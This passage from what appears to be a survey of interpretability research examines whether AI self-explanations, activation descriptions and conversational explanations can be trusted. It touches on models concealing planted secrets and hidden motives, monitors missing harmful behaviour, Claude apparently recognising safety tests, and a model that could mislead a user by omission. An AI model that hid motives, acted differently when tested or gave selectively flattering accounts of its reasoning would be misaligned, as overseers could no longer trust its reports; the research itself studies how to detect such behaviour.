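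These figures come mostly from the companies' own private tests, and the companies define their measures differently, so nobody can use them to rank the models. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies reports all the measures they recommend, which include legibility, a set of faithfulness tests, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss, and uplift. They also want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw reasoning text, because without it no one can check the other results. These results matter in practice, since OpenAI has said that its monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

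### Training models to name what influenced them

If models' explanations leave out decisive factors, developers could try rewarding the models for including them. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues did this with two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026). In one example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and is asked why. It answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", it might answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly". If the word had made no difference, the explanation should leave it out.

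For each inserted word or phrase, *I* is 1 if it changed the answer and 0 if not, and *M* is 1 if the explanation mentions it and 0 if not. The model gets a reward of 1 when *I* and *M* match and 0 otherwise. The final score, called Phi-CCT, is the correlation between *I* and *M* over the whole dataset. If 100 insertions changed the answer and 100 did not, and the model mentions 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, the score is 0.60. A model that mentions every insertion, or none, gets no credit under Phi-CCT.

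Before training, the scores were near zero. After training on inserted words, they were 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For phrases that pushed the model towards an answer, such as "my teacher believes the answer is A", they were 0.664 and 0.607, and the best score on new datasets was 0.691. The paper also reports these last three figures for a different task, in which models learned to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, so one set may be a copying error. Models trained on the yes-or-no questions still tended to leave the influential word out of their explanations, which suggests that identifying an influence and mentioning it unprompted are separate skills.

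The models' training hardly carried over from one kind of insertion to the other. Llama, trained on single words, scored 0.178 on the persuasive phrases, while training it on phrases did not help with words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. This matters because the factors a doctor worries about, such as age, are already in the patient's record rather than inserted. A model that has learned to report an inserted statement about what a teacher believes may still leave out the patient's age.

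Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions mattered before training and did not update the labels as the model changed, so a trained model may be rewarded for mentioning a word that no longer affects it. They acknowledge that part of the gain could come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels. They did not measure whether the models became worse at the tasks. The explanations also grew shorter, which reduced false mentions but may leave readers with less context.

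Sivakumaran and colleagues used several listeners in training, aiming for reasoning that other models can follow, but their gains on a planted-hint test were smaller. Neither result is yet enough reason for a hospital to trust a model's explanations without testing them.

### Explanations as arguments

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations are faithful, partly because a model writes them by the same process as any other text, with no special access to how it made its prediction. That may be too pessimistic, since Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations helped predictors slightly more than explanations by other models. But if the doubt is justified, a doctor could do what Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest and read the text as an argument about her patient, to accept or reject on its merits, instead of as a report about the model.

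The proposal is sensible when the question is about the world. A doctor can check the claim "Non-anginal pain makes heart disease less likely" against her training and the patient's record, and its truth doesn't depend on why the model answered "no". "I answered no because the pain is non-anginal" is a claim about the model, which she can't confirm with her knowledge of cardiology. A screen that offers arguments should therefore have a heading like "Evidence for and against heart disease" rather than "Why the model said no".

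Even a good argument can be one-sided. If the model answered "no" because of a hospital code, its argument may use true facts, but only those that support "no". The doctor can guard against this by asking for the strongest case on the other side or by consulting a second model. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend a similar setup, in which several models argue for different views and people make the decision. This will help most where readers can check the arguments themselves, as they could with the law-school questions.

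Herrewijnen and colleagues also propose using self-explanations to audit and debug automated decisions and to help people contest them. Reading self-explanations as arguments does not work for these uses. An engineer needs to know what caused the fault, and an applicant refused credit is entitled to know the procedure "actually applied" to her data, not just a persuasive case for refusing her. Herrewijnen and colleagues also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is compatible with their advice to read self-explanations as arguments and not as faithful accounts only if the two statements apply to different uses. A reader who will act on a belief about the model needs a faithful explanation, while a clinician who will act on a belief about her patient needs evidence that is true and fairly chosen.

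Herrewijnen and colleagues' remaining suggestion is to keep the faithful explanation and change only its wording. A tested method first works out which parts of a record affected the answer, and a language model then puts the result into plain sentences for the patient. The language model may add, drop or exaggerate a cause, so they want a fixed format and a checking step. The check is fairly easy because the evaluator can compare the sentences with the original result. If age has the most weight in that result but the sentences mention only chest pain, the explanation is wrong even if it reads well.

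## Judging descriptions in words of a model's internal states

Some recent methods use a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary words. The description is both the measurement and the message to the reader. This makes it easy to read but hard to check, because there is no separate result to compare it with.

### Three ways of turning activations into words

In this work, "an activation" usually means the whole list of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word). The main methods differ in their inputs and in what they learn from.

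| Method | Takes in | Puts out | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | One or more activations and a question | An answer | Questions whose answers researchers already know |
| Model trained to explain its own computations | A pattern of activations, or a proposed change to the model or its input | A short description, or a prediction of the effect | The results of other interpretability methods |
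| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | Four or five short passages | How well a second model can rebuild the activation from the text |

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholders and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation *v* from the original model to the oracle's own activation *h*:

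*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* ÷ ‖*v*‖

The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The oracle therefore receives the direction of *v* at a standard strength, without information about its original length. It trains on about a million examples. Some are questions about instructions the model was following, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle has to produce the words just before or after those that produced the activations.

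In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what other interpretability tools would find. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied chain-of-thought oversight.) One task is to describe what makes a pattern of activations strong. If the pattern is strong on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". Another task is to predict how the output will change when researchers overwrite an activation, and a third is to predict whether the model would change its answer if a hint were removed from the question. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour exactly in 64 percent of the overwriting cases and 83 percent of the hint cases, compared with 5 and 9 percent without training.

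A natural language autoencoder needs no correct answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making the two match. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

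fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.70. For three Claude models, the final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

Verbalizers that started as plain copies of the model wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus was prompted to read the original texts and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. The researchers admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". When a verbalizer later describes what the model is thinking, that wording comes partly from another model's guesses.

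The descriptions have still led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions kept referring to a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began. This led researchers to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

### Changing the activation

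A description of an activation implies what should happen when the activation changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line referred to a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. When this change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the second line, and the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

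This shows that the edited words correspond to something that can affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned to use "rabbit", because adding a "mouse" direction might make almost any text more likely to mention mice. A stricter test replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description. This did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently changed the rhyme of the older Haiku 3.5 when applied at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

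Another experiment avoided the problem with "mouse" because the edit did not simply insert the word the model then produced. The prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the setup, and the experiment apparently does not replicate on the public version of the model.

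Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, are more cautious. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers are penalized. The activation clearly affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the edit would have the same effect in each case.

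Whether an internal state counts as a belief matters less to an engineer than to a philosopher. Suppose a description of the heart disease model's internal state reads "patient too young for heart disease". The engineer can change "too young" to "old enough", add the difference between the corresponding vectors to the model's internal state, and see whether the answer moves from "no" towards "yes". As a control, she can do the same with an edit to an irrelevant phrase. If only the edit about age moves the answer towards "yes", she has good evidence that this direction influences the decision.

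### Rebuilding the activation from the words

Reconstruction seems to demand a specific description, since a vague one should not be enough to recover thousands of numbers. However, Šekrst and Geld point out that the description need not be correct, because the words only have to identify the activation. In the same way, a library's shelf mark leads you to exactly one book but gives little information about its plot.

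*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence of this from a similar system Chalnev developed independently. The system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Yet simple probes classified the same activations more accurately than the system did. Chalnev took the high score mainly as confirmation that the system could turn activations into text and back, not that the descriptions were good.

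False statements can even help the reconstruction. Given a text about Korean historical records, a verbalizer falsely claimed that the text mentioned a particular chronicle, but the claim still indicated the right subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims and found that, on average, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the subject damaged it more than removing unrelated false ones. The reconstruction score rose during training, while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

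The two halves of an autoencoder could also develop a private code, as other explainers and recipients can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was probably relying on the text's general meaning rather than on hidden signals in its wording or order.

That still doesn't show that a person and the reconstructor get the same information from the words. Suppose the description of the patient's record is "cautious clinical assessment". The reconstructor may have learned that this phrase goes with records of men in their forties, while the doctor takes it to mean that the model is unsure. Paraphrasing it as "careful medical evaluation" could leave both the reconstruction and the doctor's misunderstanding unchanged. To test whether people understand the descriptions,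 an evaluator would have to show them the descriptions and ask them to predict what the model will do.

Even a score of 0.70 leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained, and that 30 percent may include what matters most to the model's answer. The patient's age could account for a tiny part of an activation and still determine the answer. An engineer can check this by replacing the original activation with the reconstructed one and seeing whether the model still answers "no" at 45 and "yes" at 65.

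### Testing on a model with a known secret

Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden property and see whether a method reveals it. Karvonen and colleagues used models trained to give clues to a secret word but never say it. Their oracle, trained only on activations from the ordinary version of the model, named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models following secret encoded instructions, the scores were 59 and 52 percent. Methods that only prompted the model to reveal its secret did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret tested.

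A harder test checks whether the oracle can read knowledge that is absent from the prompt. The researchers trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods, then took activations from a prompt containing only a name. Oracles for the openly available models answered about 14 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 5 percent for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 percent correctly. The oracles could read some of the knowledge, but most of their answers were wrong. They also tended to answer even when their confidence was low, because their training had not taught them to express doubt.

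Anthropic tested its autoencoders on a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model put chocolate in recipes, among other oddities, because it had learned that the software scoring its answers supposedly favoured them. Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that an AI investigator using the autoencoders' descriptions found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without access to the training data. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3 percent.

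This is a clear improvement, but at least 85 percent of these investigations still failed. The choice of layer mattered too. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained at a later layer included some of the model's odd preferences, but not the motive behind them. An inspector who finds nothing suspicious in the descriptions therefore can't rule out a problem with the model.

A description may also be correct without having been read from the activation. The verbalizer in this experiment started as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights contained the same false lessons about the scoring software, and it could have mentioned them from memory. An evaluator can check by running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku model. If it still mentions the hidden motive as often, the descriptions are poor evidence about the suspect model.

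Planted secrets are artificial, so a method that works on them may still miss properties that arise in normal training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses real texts with known facts about their authors, such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. These facts could help a model predict the next word, but it has probably not learned to state them. The researchers also ask the model directly, in 32 wordings, to see whether it can state the fact without an autoencoder.

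Where nobody knows the right answer, researchers can only check whether the descriptions change as expected. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude recognises safety tests without saying so. The descriptions suggested that it did on 26 percent of problems in a well-known coding test and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Fewer descriptions mentioned testing when researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that the same pattern would appear if an activation merely registered artificial wording. In one test, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in what Claude wrote than in the descriptions, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests but not for estimating how often Claude suspects one.

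### Oracles that learn not to report a concept

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (July 2026) reported that training an oracle on a particular model's activations can make it worse at reading that model. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on the activations of these copies.

| Oracle asked to find "leaf" | Names the exact word | Names it or something close |
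|---|---|---|
| Trained on the ordinary model | 94% | 99% |
| Trained on a model hiding another word, such as "moon" | 71% | 86% |
| Trained on a model hiding "leaf" | 35% | 51% |

The figures are averages over the five words, for models that gave helpful clues and had trained only on the word game. That narrow training may have made the words easier to find than in the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, whose models had trained mostly on ordinary conversation. All the oracles did worse with models that had learned to refuse questions about the word, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

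Bersia and Gaintseva could still detect the missing word in the oracle's activations with a probe, but the oracle suppressed it in the later layers that produce the answer. A plausible reason is that the word was present throughout training, whatever the right answer was, so the oracle learned to treat it as background.

An overall score could easily be high despite a blind spot like this. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an autoencoder trained for one model also works on lightly retrained versions of it, with little loss in the fraction of variance explained. An inspector may therefore not need a new autoencoder after every update. But one concept may account for very little of the variance, so the score could stay high even if the descriptions left out what the update had added. The inspector should test for the concepts she is worried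 about, and compare oracles trained on different versions of the model.

### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

Li and colleagues proposed that a model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of scores shows how closely each explainer's descriptions matched existing descriptions of patterns in Llama's activations. The second shows how well another model could use descriptions of whole activations to predict which words would produce similar activations. The maximum score in both columns is 100.

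| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Match with existing descriptions | Prediction from descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama explained itself much better than Qwen explained it, especially in the second column. But Llama's predecessor explained it equally well, and the predecessor can't have had special access to a model that did not exist when it was trained. When Li and colleagues repeated the first test on Gemma-2-9B, that model scored 43 on itself, while its chat version scored 57.

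These results suggest that the advantage comes from having similar activations. Li and colleagues also propose this, and a further result supports it. Llama-3.1-8B's activations differ in size from the 70B model's, so the 70B model needs an extra layer to translate them. When the researchers prepared this layer in advance to line up the two sets of activations, the 70B model's score in the second column rose from 12.6 to 33.8. They still call the advantage privileged access, which is reasonable if the term means only that a model and its close relatives have an advantage over unrelated models.

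Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard for introspection. The model's report has to depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone. It must also come from a representation *of* those states, since every output of a network depends on its internal states. For example, a model uses its activations to judge that a review is positive, but nobody would call that introspection.

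Singh and colleagues examined different tests from those of Li and colleagues. In one, earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well or better using only the input, before the model had processed it, although the model's success had looked like self-knowledge. In a related version, they based the groups on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unconnected to the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell close to what it would score by always choosing the larger group.

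In the other test, researchers add a concept directly to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects the change. Singh and colleagues also tested a condition in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Two models that had seemed to detect tampering often reported tampering in this condition too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two situations apart, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

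Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it. Their argument also helps interpret the hint experiment by Li and colleagues, in which Qwen predicted its own behaviour exactly in 83 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for a trained Llama model. A copy of Qwen can work out how Qwen would answer if there were no hint by answering the question itself. Singh and colleagues, who make this point about earlier work by Binder and colleagues, accept that such a simulation gives a model privileged access. But they don't count it as introspection, because it doesn't require the model to represent its own states.

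### When an accurate description is enough

A user who needs only an accurate description doesn't have to settle whether the model introspects, because an equally accurate description from a closely related model is just as useful. The practical lesson from Li and colleagues is to choose an explainer whose activations resemble those of the model under study, even if a larger, unrelated model is available.

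It still matters whether the same information could be obtained from the input alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests of whether the descriptions contain known information. Their autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a whole transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. If an ordinary model can predict from the patient's record that the heart disease model is likely to say "no", the engineer gains little by running the autoencoder. The autoencoder is more useful when the answer can't be predicted from the record, for instance if the heart disease model has a hidden habit that it learned in training.

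How a description was produced also affects how much weight it deserves. An oracle asked "Does the model think the patient is too young?" can take the idea from the question and give a plausible answer. An autoencoder is given no question, so if it mentions youth, the idea can't have come from one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than specific details, particularly when a theme recurs at several nearby tokens. They established this only for claims about the text, such as whether it mentions a certain king, because claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify.

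Šekrst and Geld worry that people will treat the descriptions as testimony, partly because Anthropic announced the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". A regulator might take a description as a confession, or take the lack of any mention of wrongdoing as proof of innocence. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

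The engineer can do the same before she tells the doctor anything. If the description is that the model considers the patient too young for heart disease, she can test it by changing the age in many records. Her report of the test results will be true even if the description was a lucky guess.

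## Judging explanations given in conversation

A doctor who doesn't understand a language model's explanation can ask the model a question, as she could ask a colleague, and it can adapt its next explanation to what she said. This may correct misunderstandings that a fixed explanation, such as a highlighted record, would leave in place. But because every person gets a different explanation, the explanations are harder to test.

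### Opening the model up or asking it to teach

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two approaches. In *inspective interpretability*, researchers examine the model's internals and produce a result that others can study, such as a set of highlights or a circuit diagram. In *agentic interpretability*, the model itself helps a person understand it.

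The second approach has three components. The model gives proactive assistance by offering clarifications and suggesting what to explore without waiting for a question. The explanation develops over several turns. The third component is a "mutual mental model", in which the model keeps track of what the person knows and has misunderstood, while the person forms a better picture of the model. The model's record of the person may be just the earlier conversation or a separate, organised list. Without such a record, the model has to guess what the person needs or explain everything. Hilton similarly described explanation between people as closing a gap in the listener's knowledge.

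Suppose the doctor asks the heart disease model why it answered "no" for the man in his forties. It replies that his pain is non-anginal and his heart trace is normal, then asks her to predict its answer for the same man at 65. She says "no", because the pain would be the same. This shows that she thinks the type of pain decides the answer, so the model tells her that it would probably answer "yes" at 65 and suggests running copies of the record with the age set to 50, 55 and 60. It doesn't define non-anginal pain, since she has already used the term correctly. Finally, it shows her a new patient and asks her to predict its answer.

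This conversation corrects the mistake that the one-sentence explanation caused, but only because the model's question was about age. If the question had been about cholesterol, she might have left with the same false belief and more confidence in it. The model's claim about the man at 65 is also a self-explanation and could be wrong. Running the altered records settles whether the claim is right, so the model's most useful contribution was suggesting that test.

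### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero's games

The closest evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) studies AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing only against itself.

They first searched its activations for directions that might represent concepts. At each step, they compared the activations *z*⁺ along the line of play AlphaZero preferred with the activations *z*⁻ along a line it had rejected. They then looked for the simplest vector *v* that separated the two:

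minimise ‖*v*‖₁, such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step

For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that patterns in human games could represent just as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games.

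Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
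| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. No comparison group of grandmasters studied ordinary positions, so practice or easier puzzles in the second test could explain part of the gain. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison for an earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of the concept.

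The scoring may also have missed some learning. In the final test, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. One player studied a concept that combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. That player found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles before studying the concept and in two of four afterwards. With another concept, a player found the right move at first but rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance in a later puzzle.

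The teaching used fixed examples and no dialogue, so it is evidence that experts can learn from a machine, but not that conversation helps them do so. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, which would show them why their plans fail. Kim and colleagues imagine a version with a language model that assesses what each player understands and designs puzzles to match.

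### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had no names for the concepts they learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for such concepts, because a familiar word encourages them to assume that the model's concept matches their own. For example, researchers found an activation that roughly tracked whether a text was positive and called it a "sentiment neuron", although it may differ systematically from what people mean by sentiment.

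One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. In one experiment, the language model Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained the new word to represent the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. The gap is modest, but it let people see that the responses Gemma scores low are often refusals.

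Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask the model what its new words meant. They tested the answers by "plug-in evaluation", which replaces the new word in the prompt with the model's description of it and measures whether the responses change in the same way:

gap closed = (score with the description − ordinary score) ÷ (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

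| What the new word asks for | New word | Longer description | Most common synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| A refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 25% |

A figure above 100 percent means that the responses went further than the training examples.

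In an earlier, informal test, Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average to 15.8, closing 65 percent of the gap. The same request cut the median length of answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models in ways people would not expect.

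A description can therefore pass a test on the model and still fail as communication, since nobody who read that a word means "lack" would expect one-sentence answers. The longer descriptions have another weakness as evidence of self-knowledge, because Gemini wrote them by summarising Gemma's replies to 12 questions. For the "like" concept, Gemini may have described Gemma's writing style instead of what Gemma said about the word.

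### What trials with people have found

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first on their own and again after seeing an AI's prediction with explanations. Some explored the explanations on a dashboard and others in a conversation. The explanations included the most important features and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction.

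Conversation improved understanding and trust only a little compared with the dashboard. People relied too much on the AI with both, and more so when a language model ran the conversation. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. Being able to ask any question could easily strengthen this illusion, because each fluent answer feels like progress.

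*Conversational Explanations* (2025) reports more encouraging results. People who were not AI experts made more accurate decisions after discussing explanations with either EMCEE, a purpose-built system, or the general model LLaVA-1.5. EMCEE's users reported the largest gains in understanding, but the loan trial is a reason to distrust such self-ratings. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), participants scored only 47 to 50 percent on understanding the model and 32 to 34 percent on identifying its errors. The planned full study adds a group without assistance, to separate the effect of explanations from that of feedback on people's decisions.

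*Explanation Navigator* (2026), which compares dashboards with conversations, raises the possibility that more information won't help someone who has misread the first explanation. If a doctor thinks a yellow highlight means "this raised the risk" when it only means "this mattered", she will form more false beliefs as she sees more highlights. A conversation helps only if the explainer discovers the mistake, for instance by asking her what the colour means.

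The loan trial tested conversation as a way to deliver standard explanations of a separate model, so it did not test Kim and colleagues' proposal that a language model teach people about itself.

### Why no two conversations match

Kim and colleagues describe the person in such a conversation as "entangled" in the loop, because her replies are part of the method that produces the explanation. Even doctors with the same training will ask different questions, and a language model may respond differently to small changes in wording. If a doctor could plausibly ask any of four questions at each of five turns, there would be 4⁵, or 1,024, possible sequences of questions, before counting differences in the model's answers.

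An explanation given in conversation may also have no fixed form for a committee to inspect. Everyone on the committee sees the same highlights on a record, but a transcript shows only one doctor's conversation, and the next doctor will have a different one. Kim and colleagues add that models often lack information about the causes of their own behavior, so a model may be unable to answer the doctor's best question.

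Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues renewed this criticism in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (January 2026). They object that the explanation depends on the course of the conversation, which makes it hard to reproduce results, run controlled comparisons and isolate causes. Kim and colleagues had already conceded most of this. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a model's fluent reasons may not reflect the computation behind its output, and that the model may invent facts about itself. This objection is more serious, because a model can give the same false account in every conversation, and the results would then be reproducible but still false.

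### Testing the proposed solutions

Kim and colleagues mainly propose measuring what people can do after the conversation. Evaluators might check whether engineers debug a model faster or whether a chess player's rating rises. When the model's answers are available, evaluators can test whether people correctly predict those answers on new cases.

Explanations given in conversation are hard to reproduce because no two conversations are the same. Researchers can deal with much of this problem by comparing what people learn, as they do with lessons by human teachers, which also vary. For example, a hospital could randomly assign doctors to a conversation or a fixed written explanation, give both groups the same amount of time, and have everyone predict the model's answers for the same 20 new records. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025)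 used similar controls in a study of language models explaining topics to people, with a 15-minute limit and questionnaires before and after.

Differences between conversations still make such a trial more expensive. As a rule of thumb, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level requires

people in each group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation of scores ÷ difference between the groups)²

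Suppose conversation helps doctors predict two more of the 20 answers correctly. With a standard deviation of 3, the trial needs 36 doctors in each group. If differences between the conversations raise the standard deviation to 4, it needs 64 in each group. The trial also won't show which part of the conversation helped.

The choice of which outcome to measure also matters. Doctors might diagnose more patients correctly because the conversation taught them some cardiology, even if everything the model said about itself was false. Having doctors predict the model's behavior is a better test of what they learned about it, if the records include cases where a false account would lead to wrong predictions.

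Kim and colleagues also suggest using language models to simulate the person, as a quick, inexpensive signal during development. Hong and Roth's results are a reason for caution, since explanations helped their language models far more than they helped people. Simulated users are more useful for finding gaps in a model's explanations. An evaluator could run 500 conversations with simulated doctors who never ask about age and count how often the heart disease model mentions it anyway. A low count would show that the model's help depends on the doctor already knowing what to ask.

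Their third suggestion is for the model to end with a summary, like the notes of a meeting, which people can check and improve. Evaluators can then test each claim in this fixed text by changing the record. But the summary may leave out something false that the model said earlier, so evaluators should also keep the full transcript. The doctor may also remember the conversation differently. She could write down what she has learned before reading the summary, so that any differences show where she and the model misunderstood each other.

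Zhu and colleagues' own standard is close to these proposals. They want to judge explanations by whether people can predict, prevent and diagnose failures, rather than by how accurately the explanations represent a model's internals. End-task results are therefore valuable to both sides.

### A model that knows what you will miss

A record of what a person knows can help a model teach that person or mislead them. A model that has learned that the doctor thinks mainly about chest pain could keep giving her accurate facts about chest pain and never mention the hospital code that determined its answer. It could do this without intending to deceive her. If its training rewarded conversations that satisfied users, it could learn to confirm what they already believed.

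Kim and colleagues accept that agentic interpretability depends on a cooperative model and may not be the right tool for a deceptive one. They also accept that it may miss important behaviours because it favours interaction. Inspective methods, they write, may suit high-stakes, safety-critical work better, including audits for deception or hidden goals. In June 2025 they wrote that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that people should use this period to catch up in understanding them. The claim about deception covered the models of the time, so each new model needs its own evidence.

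They also propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while changing its internals. An engineer might put the older man's age-related activations into the younger man's run, see the answer change to "yes", and ask the model why. If the model cites cholesterol, the intervention shows that its explanation is false, but not necessarily a lie, because the model may be unable to detect the change.

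Kim and colleagues argue that a deceptive model would also have difficulty staying consistent in a long conversation. This protection is limited because a false story about chest pain can be consistent. The interventions are a stronger check because their results don't depend on the model's cooperation.

The two approaches can also work together when nobody suspects deception. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat assistant that takes questions in ordinary language, chooses an inspection tool, runs it on the model under study and explains the output. A user can ask how a model connects the word "she" to the rest of a sentence and receive an interactive chart with a written explanation. Other people can then check the explanation against the chart. The paper demonstrates the assistant but does not include a user study, so whether it helps people understand models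 better is an open question.

### When people explain things to models

People also explain things to models, usually to make them behave differently. Kim and colleagues call this "case improve", and learning from a model "case learn". They judge the first by comparing the original model *M* with the changed model *M*′. If *f* measures how well an output fits what the person meant, the explanation has worked when

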